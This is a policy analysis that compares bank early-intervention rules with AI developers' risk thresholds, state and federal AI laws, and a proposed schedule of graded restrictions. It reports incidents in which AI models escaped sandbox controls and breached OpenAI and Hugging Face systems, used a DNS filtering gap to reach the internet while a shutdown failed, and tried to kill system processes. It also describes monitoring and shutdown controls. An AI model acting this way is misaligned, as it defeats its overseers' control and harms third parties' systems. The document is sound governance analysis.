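The Federal Reserve has also not finished a rule that Congress ordered in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, with an effective date of January 2012. The rule was meant to make the Federal Reserve deal with problems at certain financial institutions earlier. The Federal Reserve argues that its other rules already do most of this, but in May 2025 its chair told GAO that it was still assessing what to do about the rest. A legislature that wants a binding trigger should therefore write the numerical threshold and the deadline into the law.

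### Strict and lenient examiners

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 US bank examinations between 2000 and 2023. Examiners' ratings predicted failure within a year very well. In the year before failure, 70 percent of the ratings were 5, and only 7 percent were 1 or 2. The ratings predicted later failures less accurately than simple financial measures did. Over the five years before failure, nearly half the ratings were still 2.

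More than 80 percent of the failed banks had faced public enforcement action by a federal agency, but only about 25 percent had received a formal PCA order. GAO counts many more failed banks as having gone through PCA because it includes those under the automatic restrictions, which need no order. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors often had too little time to issue an order, since many banks became critically undercapitalized only shortly before they failed.

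Examiners also influence the capital figures that trigger PCA. In the quarter after an examination, banks within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of revising their reported equity downward, compared with 3 percent for surviving banks. Failing banks' equity fell by about 9 percent of assets in their last five years, and about 4 points of that came from revisions to earlier reports. Among banks where federal and state examiners took turns, revisions were more common after federal examinations, which suggests that the examiners caused at least some of them. In a revised version of the paper, Correia and colleagues conclude that supervisors help produce the hard information on which they base closures. A capital rule still leaves room for judgement, because a lenient examiner can let a bank report a higher ratio.

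Federal examiners tend to give the same bank a worse rating than state examiners do, and Correia and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect of strict supervision. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some banks were due for a federal examination next only because state examiners had led the previous one. The comparison covers state-chartered banks that had good ratings before the crisis and less than $10 billion in assets.

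PCA applied to every bank in the sample, but stricter supervision still made a bank 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, when the average failure rate was 3.4 percent. Strictly supervised banks recognized more losses and paid lower dividends. Those that failed closed about a year sooner, and they cost the insurer less, by about 9 percent of assets, compared with an average cost of 23 percent of assets.

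Strict supervision can lower the cost of each failure but raise the total cost, because more banks fail. If 3.4 percent of banks fail under lenient supervision and cost the insurer 23 percent of their assets, while 6.6 percent fail under strict supervision and cost 14 percent, the insurer's total cost rises from 0.78 to 0.92 percent of all the banks' assets, assuming the banks are of equal size. Strictness would save the insurer money only if enough of the banks that lenient supervisors spared later failed. It also hurt the economy, since strictly supervised banks lent less in every category, including business loans, which had lower default rates during the crisis. Earlier closure was better for the insurer when a bank was going to fail anyway, but the study does not show that supervisors should have been stricter with every weak bank.

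### Early intervention in the EU

The EU's early intervention rules are in Articles 27 to 29 of the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014). Under Article 27, supervisors can step in when a bank breaches its capital requirements or certain other rules, or is likely to do so in the near future. Signs of a likely breach include a rapid decline in liquidity and a rise in bad loans or debt.

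The directive also suggests a numerical marker, set 1.5 percentage points above the bank's capital requirement. If a bank must hold total capital of 11 percent of its risk-weighted assets, the marker is 12.5 percent. A ratio of 12.4 percent would fall below that marker, but in the US it would be comfortably above the 10 percent standard for a well-capitalized bank. The EU's marker can therefore give an earlier warning than PCA, but supervisors do not have to use it, and they do not have to act when a bank falls below it.

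| Article | When supervisors can use it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | The bank has breached its requirements or is likely to soon | Make it carry out its recovery plan, set a timetable for fixing its problems, call a shareholders' meeting, replace unfit managers, or change its strategy or structure |
| 28 | Its finances have deteriorated significantly, or it has seriously broken the law, and Article 27 measures would not be enough | Remove some or all of its senior managers and directors |
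| 29 | Replacing them would not be enough | Appoint a temporary administrator, normally for up to a year |

These powers partly duplicate the ones supervisors already had under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive. That law lets supervisors order many of the same changes when they have evidence that a bank is likely to breach its requirements within 12 months. A supervisor might prefer to use the directive, because news that a bank was under "early intervention" could frighten its depositors.

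The European Commission acknowledged in its 2023 reform proposal that supervisors had seldom used their early intervention powers. It blamed legal uncertainty about the triggers and the overlap with supervisors' ordinary powers. Rare use is weak evidence of forbearance, since supervisors may have achieved the same results with their ordinary powers. But the uncertainty could have delayed action, because a supervisor who is unsure whether a trigger applies has a reason to wait for more evidence.

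Under rules the EU has now changed, supervisors will be able to use early intervention sooner and demand a plan for winding a bank down, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *New EU rules on bank crisis management and deposit insurance (Part 1)* (2026). The reform also removes some of the overlap between early intervention and supervisors' ordinary powers. Supervisors must tell the resolution authority, the agency that handles failing banks, when the conditions for early intervention are met and what action they take. They must also warn it of any material risk that a bank will fail. The resolution authority can then start preparing a sale, for example by requiring the bank to share information with potential buyers.

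The new directive took effect on May 10, 2026, but member states have until May 11, 2028 to put it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Early intervention measures, conditions for resolution and funding of resolution action (BRRD3)*. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that a companion regulation for the banking union (mainly the eurozone countries) will apply from May 11, 2028, with some exceptions.

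EU authorities also have more discretion than US supervisors when a bank fails. A resolution authority takes charge only if the bank is failing or likely to fail, no private solution is available, and intervention is in the public interest. In 2017 the eurozone's resolution authority decided that two failing banks in Italy's Veneto region did not meet the public interest test. Many other small and medium-sized banks also went through national procedures, often at taxpayers' expense. The current rules can leave a failing bank in limbo if it qualifies for neither resolution nor national insolvency proceedings. The reform is meant to prevent this, but according to Clifford Chance it requires only that a bank being wound up leave the market "within a reasonable timeframe." PCA sets a 90-day deadline, though supervisors can extend it.

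### Late triggers and ignored warnings

In most of the US bank failures after 2007, the trigger came late and supervisors were slow to act on earlier warnings. Supervisors mostly met the mandatory deadline for closure, but the losses were already large by then. A duty to act on watch lists would have made them start earlier at most of these banks, but not at the roughly 44 of the 252 banks in GAO's review that were on no list in their last two years.

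The main problem at Signature, SVB and India's Yes Bank was that supervisors did not act on information they already had. Inaction also explains much of the cost of the savings and loan crisis, though a mandatory deadline there would have needed public money to back it.

A legislature could require supervisors to respond to early warnings without requiring a severe response. In Correia and colleagues' data, about 6 percent of banks rated 4 and 30 percent of banks rated 5 failed within three years. Some of the others may have survived because supervisors acted, but a law that closed every bank with these ratings would still have closed many that could have recovered. The law could instead give supervisors 90 days after putting a bank on a watch list to restrict its growth or explain in writing why they had not. For the typical bank on the watch list that failed, this deadline would have left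 about 540 days for the restriction to work.

Supervisors could avoid the duty under this approach by keeping a bank off the list. The EU's new notification rule has the same weakness, because the supervisor decides whether the conditions for early intervention are met. A trigger calculated from the bank's published accounts would be harder to withhold, and simple financial measures were better than ratings at predicting failures more than a year ahead. A dangerous result from outside testers of an AI model could automatically start the regulator's deadline to respond. The regulator would choose the response, but if it missed the deadline, a temporary limit on wider use of the model would take effect.

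## What happens now when an AI developer crosses a risk threshold

As of December 2026, no US law sets a level of danger at which an AI developer must stop training a model or withdraw it. The existing graded levels are in the companies' own safety frameworks, which the companies can rewrite. State laws require the largest developers to publish and follow a framework. The European Commission can restrict a model but does not have to.

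### Three companies' frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It sets four thresholds, and for each one Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks every developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, including filters, access controls and security against theft | Make a strong argument that misuse or theft of the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely |
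| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply equally strong protections to more kinds of use | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security that can resist most state hacking |
| A developer relies heavily on models that could plausibly sabotage its work and raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities, behavior and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the models will not do this |
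| Models can replace all the company's researchers, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and analyze all critical development work, run ambitious security projects and get outside review | Make a strong argument that users, insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation at the first threshold but makes no guarantee at the fourth, which is also the hardest to measure. If computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a developer's effective training by 9 in a year, the pace of progress has doubled when they multiply it by 81, because that is two years' growth in one year. In July Anthropic specified that a model has not crossed this threshold if AI is speeding up research dramatically but other factors are slowing it down by as much. It reasoned that the trend would then probably continue rather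 than accelerate. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI to do its research without reaching the threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether to go ahead. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve.

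OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is closer to a graduated system, with two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

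The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. The company's own governance bodies decide whether its safeguards are adequate. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed all three companies among those with conditions for halting both development and deployment. Anthropic changed its conditions two months later.

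### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without such safeguards.

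Anthropic had loosened some of the details by then. Its log of the policy's history includes a review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late and left out some basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show the safety margin the policy required. It judged that none of this had added much risk. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and dropped the fixed margin, arguing that the old schedule led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the right margin. Thrift regulators in the 1980s also relaxed standards that firms were failing to meet, though Anthropic's lapses were far smaller and it disclosed them itself.

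On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it published version 3 of its policy, which dropped the general commitment to pause. The timing does not prove a connection, but Anthropic gave up the commitment when it was most likely to become a burden.

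Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated research threshold:

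- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will delay until it matches their safeguards.

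Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell whether one is. Anthropic would lose the most by pausing in such a race. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause at any time, and it says it would strongly consider doing so in other situations.

The argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals catch up. But as with bank closures, a commitment matters most when it is hard to keep. ARI objects more generally that under self-regulation developers "can revise their own safety commitments at will." Anthropic partly agrees, writing that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide whose safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for combining agreements among companies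 with government action to set the pace.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards to see what its models could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which jobs could resume.

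On August 7, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to deploy. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra jobs that did not yet meet a new security standard.

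OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra was the first model to reach Critical, the company's top risk level. But Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so models that OpenAI had not rated Critical had already broken into another company's systems. This suggests that the Critical level was too high to warn of this kind of harm. OpenAI may still have classified those models correctly, because a Critical model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

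OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a flag. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

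This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as PCA does when a bank is critically undercapitalized. But it is still slow for an AI agent. If each of the two steps takes the full 30 minutes, an agent that takes ten actions a second could take 36,000 actions in that time.

The second pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in a training run was assigned to look up information. It failed to reach a search engine directly, then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. But the system for stopping the model failed, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*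 (2026).

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the service it sells to other companies kept running. OpenAI decided not to restart the run in which the escape happened, even though its reward system already penalized such escapes. It planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on task.

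Several lasting changes followed:

- On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still writing the rules for this and described full safety cases, like those in aviation, as an aspiration.
- In October the company ended internet access during frontier training, as Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported.
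- In November it introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job now stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The automatic stop is the closest equivalent in AI development to the PCA restrictions that apply without an order. But OpenAI wrote the rule and can change it, and nobody outside the company could have required either pause or decided when it should end. An incident and a capability threshold led to the August pause, and an incident led to the September one. In August, OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach beyond its existing framework.

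The pauses are also relevant to Anthropic's argument about competitors. OpenAI stopped part of its work twice within three months and still released GPT-6.2 by November, so a company can pause alone for a week or two and stay competitive. OpenAI's experience doesn't show whether a company could do the same for six months.

### What the state laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains frontier models must write, publish and follow a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The state does not set the thresholds. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

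This turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, but perhaps not the most important ones. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU's AI Act. It covers released models and only some of the risks from internal use. Anthropic also deals with the California definitions in separate compliance documents. A developer that breaks a promise in its better-known policy may therefore not break the law unless its compliance document repeats that promise. The penalty is also small. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, whereas delaying a model cost its developer $100 million in the earlier example.

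New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois has passed the third such state law, Senate Bill 315. ARI criticizes the state laws because they require developers to publish a framework but do not guarantee that it is adequate.

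### Federal powers, existing and proposed

The federal government already seems to be influencing model releases. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria," but it named no model. Axios reported the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic were going through a voluntary federal review whose details the government had not published. The two accounts may describe the same process, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill could treat a request to wait as an order. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell what triggers a delay or whether officials treat companies alike.

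The FRONTIER Act would replace this with a written procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. It sorts developers into three tiers by size rather than danger. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish information about it and report incidents. Companies with higher revenue and AI spending would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. The largest companies, roughly five, would have to hire a licensed organization to assess them continuously.

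Developers in all three tiers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. An incident could count even if it harmed nobody, for example if someone gained unauthorized access to a model's weights, a model deceived its developer to get around controls, or a developer lost control of a model.

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that a catastrophic risk is imminent. A catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The first order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer would get a quick hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million, with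 each day counted as a separate violation, and willful violations would be crimes. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk, so the bill would end informal vetoes made for that reason.

The bill provides little between reporting and the emergency power. The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as a loss of control, which OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours. But the breach fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so no restriction would have followed unless the Secretary found that something much worse was imminent.

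The bill also does little to ensure that a warning leads to an order. Only the organizations assessing the five or so largest companies would have to refer an imminent danger to the government, and the Secretary would not have to act on a referral. The bill gives the new office no funding and no power to demand documents.

ARI proposes a tighter limit on emergency orders. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed maximum period. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the government would have three days to assemble evidence about a model that its developer might not fully understand.

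The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, though states could still regulate how companies deploy AI. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The news site Transformer judged in November that the Democrats' midterm victory had made strong AI legislation much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature.

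### The European Commission

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, even if the Commission has not ordered it to do so.

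The stronger measures depend on the Commission's judgement. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, or to withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, which would be hard to treat as a routine expense.

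Developers that sign the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This promise to stop is broader than the one in Anthropic's current policy because it doesn't depend on what competitors do. But the developer decides what is acceptable, and the European Commission would have to show that the decision was wrong.

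### If nobody acts

| Rule | Kind | Graded levels | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, for comparison | Automatic duties, plus discretionary powers | Five capital categories | Limits on dividends and growth start anyway, and the supervisor must normally close the worst banks |
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary promise | Four thresholds for different dangers, not one ladder | Work continues, and the next risk report is due within three to six months |
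| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary promise | Two for each of three dangers | The company breaks its promise, with no outside enforcement under the framework |
| OpenAI's stop on internet access | Voluntary, but automatic once in place | One | The job stops |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Voluntary promise | Alert thresholds below the critical levels | The company breaks its promise, as with OpenAI |
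| California's law | Automatic duty to publish, report and comply | None set by the state | The model stays in use, and the developer pays only if the attorney general sues |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Automatic duty to report, discretionary power to restrict | Three by company size, none by danger | The model stays in use |
| European Commission's powers | Automatic duty to assess and report, discretionary power to restrict | One category for systemic risk | The model stays on the market |
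| Federal release reviews | Reportedly voluntary | Unpublished | Unknown |

Under PCA, a decision to keep a failing bank open lapses unless the supervisor renews it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the restriction on a model would lapse. If the Secretary did nothing after a provisional and a final order, a model that had been too dangerous to run could return to use after 135 days, even if its developer had not fixed the problem. Expiry dates protect companies from an official who wants to keep a model off the market on thin evidence, but so do the bill's other provisions: a hearing, a burden of proof on the government, and a requirement that the Secretary lift an order once the danger has passed.

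## Restrictions for each level of an AI schedule

An order that lasts long enough can still fail if it restricts the wrong thing. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To ensure compliance, Anthropic turned both models off for all customers the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but a demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known software flaws.

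### Five tests for a restriction

Before attaching a restriction to a level, a regulator should ask:

1. Does it act on the source of the danger?
2. How soon does it work?
3. Can the regulator reverse it?
4. Can outsiders check that the developer complies?
5. Could it make matters worse?

The June order did well on three of these. It worked within hours, and anyone could check it by trying to use the models. It was also reversible, since both models returned on July 1 with new safeguards and changes to access (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*).

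Whether the order reduced the danger is disputed. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws. If so, removing Fable 5 protected almost nobody. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make this argument, but the government published no evidence against it. The order also took a tool away from network defenders. On June 26 the government let a small group of them use Mythos 5 again, so a narrower limit might have been enough from the start.

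### Comparing the restrictions

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of ways to restrict a model already in public use. A developer could block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, ban some uses, or shut the model down. Restrictions could start automatically when a failure would spread quickly, and people would decide the cases that needed careful thought.

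That list was mainly about customers, but several of the incidents of 2026 began inside the companies, with models still in training or testing. Mehta's controls for the hypothetical Model X, such as cutting its link to a software pipeline, suit these incidents better. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) addresses who should get access. It points out that safety frameworks set out what developers should do as models improve but contain little about which users may have the new abilities. It would use the frameworks' existing thresholds to sort users into tiers.

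| Restriction | Danger it reduces | Time to work | Can it be undone? | How to check it | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Misuse and misbehavior that nobody would notice | Weeks to install, then minutes | Yes | Stage harmless incidents | False alarms wear out the reviewers |
| Remediation plan | None until the developer carries it out | Months | Yes | Compare the work with the plan's deadlines | It can excuse further delay |
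| Limits on users or tools | Misuse, and damage by agents | Hours | Yes | Try to get in from a blocked account | Network defenders lose a useful tool |
| Limits on internal use | Sabotage and escapes | Hours | Yes | Read the access logs | Staff move to a model with less monitoring |
| Security upgrades | Theft and escapes | Weeks or months | Seldom necessary | Hire outsiders to attempt a break-in | Rushed changes create new flaws |
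| Ban on releasing weights | Permanent spread of a dangerous model | At once | Yes, unlike a release | Look for published copies | Researchers and small companies lose access |
| Training pause | New abilities, and escapes during training | Minutes, if the stop works | Yes, but the lost time is gone | Measure computing use at data centers | Less careful rivals catch up |
| Withdrawal of a model | Misuse by customers | Hours | Yes | Try to use the model | Services that depend on it fail |

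A remediation plan does not contain the danger by itself, so it needs a restriction that keeps it from growing in the meantime. PCA pairs the capital restoration plan with a limit on growth. ARI similarly proposes that development or deployment stop while a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

Limits on internal use can also produce evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks because it was failing in ways that earlier tests had missed. IT Brief New Zealand reported that in one case the model tried to kill every process it had permission to stop on the system where it was working, but the command timed out. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and restored limited access. Its first controls were deliberately strict, and it later loosened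 them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A regulator could also start strict and loosen later with any restriction that is easy to reverse.

A training pause requires a reliable way to stop the run. After the alert on September 20, OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot. Regulators should therefore test the shutdown mechanism before they need it. A pause should also exempt safety research where possible. When OpenAI moved paused work to more secure systems in August, it prioritized safety and alignment research.

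Withdrawing a model does more harm when more people depend on it. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many services relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues warned that shutting down a widely used model could lead to deaths in some industries, and recommended that developers arrange fallbacks for customers in advance. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's customers could switch to older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026.

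### Why limits on releasing weights must come early

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the other restrictions stop working, because the developer can no longer block users, monitor them or withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their proposal for this reason.

A limit on release also needs a wider safety margin. In the earlier example, the danger level was a 60 percent success rate on cyberattack tasks, and a developer that kept its model on its own servers needed an early-warning threshold of 40 percent. Suppose the developer wants to publish the weights instead. Testers might have missed 5 points of ability, and users' new tools and extra training might add another point a month over the two years the model stays in use.

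- Margin: 5 + (1 × 24) = 29 points
- Highest safe score for release: 60 − 29 = 31 percent

A developer can respond to what users discover about a hosted model, but has to allow for those discoveries before publishing one. Publication can also endanger other companies' models. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional scenarios, people use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a stronger model's safeguards, and the stronger model's developer has to withdraw it.

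A ban on releasing model weights harms outside researchers and small companies, who use published weights to study models and build on them. But a regulator can lift a mistaken ban later, while nobody can take back weights that have been published.

### Bank counterparts

| AI restriction | Closest bank measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Close supervision of an undercapitalized bank | Agents can act in seconds |
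| Remediation plan | Capital restoration plan | AI has no agreed ratio to restore |
| Limits on users or tools | Limits on growth and new branches | A developer can also cut off existing users |
| Limits on internal use | Orders to stop risky activities | A model may do the developer's own research, including safety research |
| Security upgrades | Raising new capital | Capital absorbs any kind of loss, while security prevents only some |
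| Ban on releasing weights | Ban on dividends | A court can sometimes recover a dividend, but nobody can recover every copy of a model |
| Training pause | Limit on asset growth | Better methods can produce a stronger model without more computing power |
| Withdrawal of a model | None | The developer still has the model |

PCA's last step, closure, has no good equivalent either. Closing a bank ends its lending, and a receiver sells the loans and pays the depositors, but a closed AI developer would leave behind its trained models and a staff who know how to build more. In an ordinary bankruptcy, creditors could sell the weights to a buyer with worse security, and the staff could join competitors. The harshest level should therefore secure the weights and keep the company solvent enough to guard them. Mehta suggests that developers write retirement and emergency shutdown plans, modeled on the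 "living wills" that large banks write for their own failure. Writing them would show which systems depend on a model before anyone has to switch it off.

PCA restricts a whole bank, whereas the June order restricted two models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that regulation should mainly target large developers, because some risks, such as leaks of secret training methods or sabotage by an insider, do not belong to any one model. It also notes that OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many larger ones at math and coding but almost certainly used too little compute for California's failed 2024 bill, Senate Bill 1047, to cover it. A schedule needs both company-wide and model-specific restrictions. Security and monitoring duties should cover the whole company, because a thief or an escaped agent can reach several models at once. Withdrawals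 and limits on users should apply only to the model that caused the problem, so that customers can switch to another.

### A schedule with four levels

The example schedule below covers cyberattacks, and a real one would need similar scales for other dangers. It uses two measurements by outside testers, the model's success rate on cyberattack tasks and the share of staged attacks that the developer's safeguards stop. The staged attacks include attempts to misuse the model, steal it or help it escape.

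| Level | Model's score | Staged attacks that safeguards must stop | Automatic restrictions if they fail | What the regulator may add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% or more | No standard | In every case: no release of weights, monthly tests, and a security plan within 30 days | Extra tests |
| 2 | 40% or more | 90% | No new users or tools, and a remediation plan within 30 days | Closer monitoring, an outside audit |
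| 3 | 50% or more | 95% | Approved users only, no outside connections for internal agents, no larger training runs | A pause in all training |
| 4 | 60% or more | 99% | Withdrawal, except for network defenders and safety researchers, and no training of stronger models | Storage of the weights on isolated servers |

Each level keeps the restrictions of the levels below it. A developer whose safeguards meet the standard for its model's score has only the level 1 duties. The standard rises with the score, much as a bank needs more capital when it holds riskier assets. After a serious incident, the regulator may move a developer up one level, just as bank supervisors can treat a bank as if it were one capital category lower.

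Automatic restrictions start when the developer receives the test result. The developer then has seven days to dispute it, and a second team repeats the test within another seven. The restrictions stay in force during this time. Before adding anything from the last column, the regulator must give the developer seven days to respond, unless serious harm is imminent. At level 4, the developer can also ask for a court ruling within 14 days. The regulator must justify level 4 restrictions in writing every 30 days, and the court can lift them if it misses a deadline.

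A bank leaves PCA by rebuilding its capital, but a developer has to leave by strengthening its safeguards, because a model seldom loses an ability. At level 4, it is hard to prove that the safeguards are strong enough. To be 95 percent confident that they stop at least 99 percent of attacks, testers need about 300 staged attacks without a success (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Real attackers also look for weaknesses that testers missed. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. If the 99 percent standard is also out of reach, a level 4 withdrawal could last indefinitely, and legislators should know that when they set the standard.

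### One developer, four levels

Northfield is an invented developer whose public model improves by 3 points a month.

| Date | Score | Attacks stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | 32% | Not tested | Level 1. Northfield may not publish the weights and must submit a security plan by February 10. |
| April 12 | 41% | 82% | Level 2. It may not add users or tools, and its remediation plan is due on May 12. |
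| July 12 | 50% | 91% | Level 3. Only approved users keep access, internal agents lose their outside connections, and larger training runs must wait. |
| September 13 | 56% | 95% | The safeguards meet the standard, so the level 2 and 3 restrictions end. |
| November 8 | 62% | 96% | Level 4. Northfield withdraws the model for most customers. |
| December 13 | 62% | All 300 | Approved users return at once, and everyone else on January 12, 2028. |

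In April, Northfield disputes its score. A second team tests the model on April 26 and gets 42 percent, so the restrictions stand. By July, Northfield's safeguards have improved enough to meet the level 2 standard, but the model has improved too and now needs the level 3 standard.

On July 13, the regulator proposes a pause in all training. Northfield replies on July 20 that it needs small training runs to test its new safeguards, and the regulator drops the proposal. In September, once the restrictions end, Northfield starts a larger run, and in October it uses an early version of the result to update its public model. The update scores at level 4 in the November test. Customers go back to the September version, whose safeguards still meet the standard for its score. A judge rules on November 22 that the reading was sound.

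#### If the reading is late

Suppose instead that the testers fail to draw out the model's full ability, so every score is 15 points too low. Because scores rise 3 points a month, Northfield reaches each level five months late, entering level 1 on June 14.

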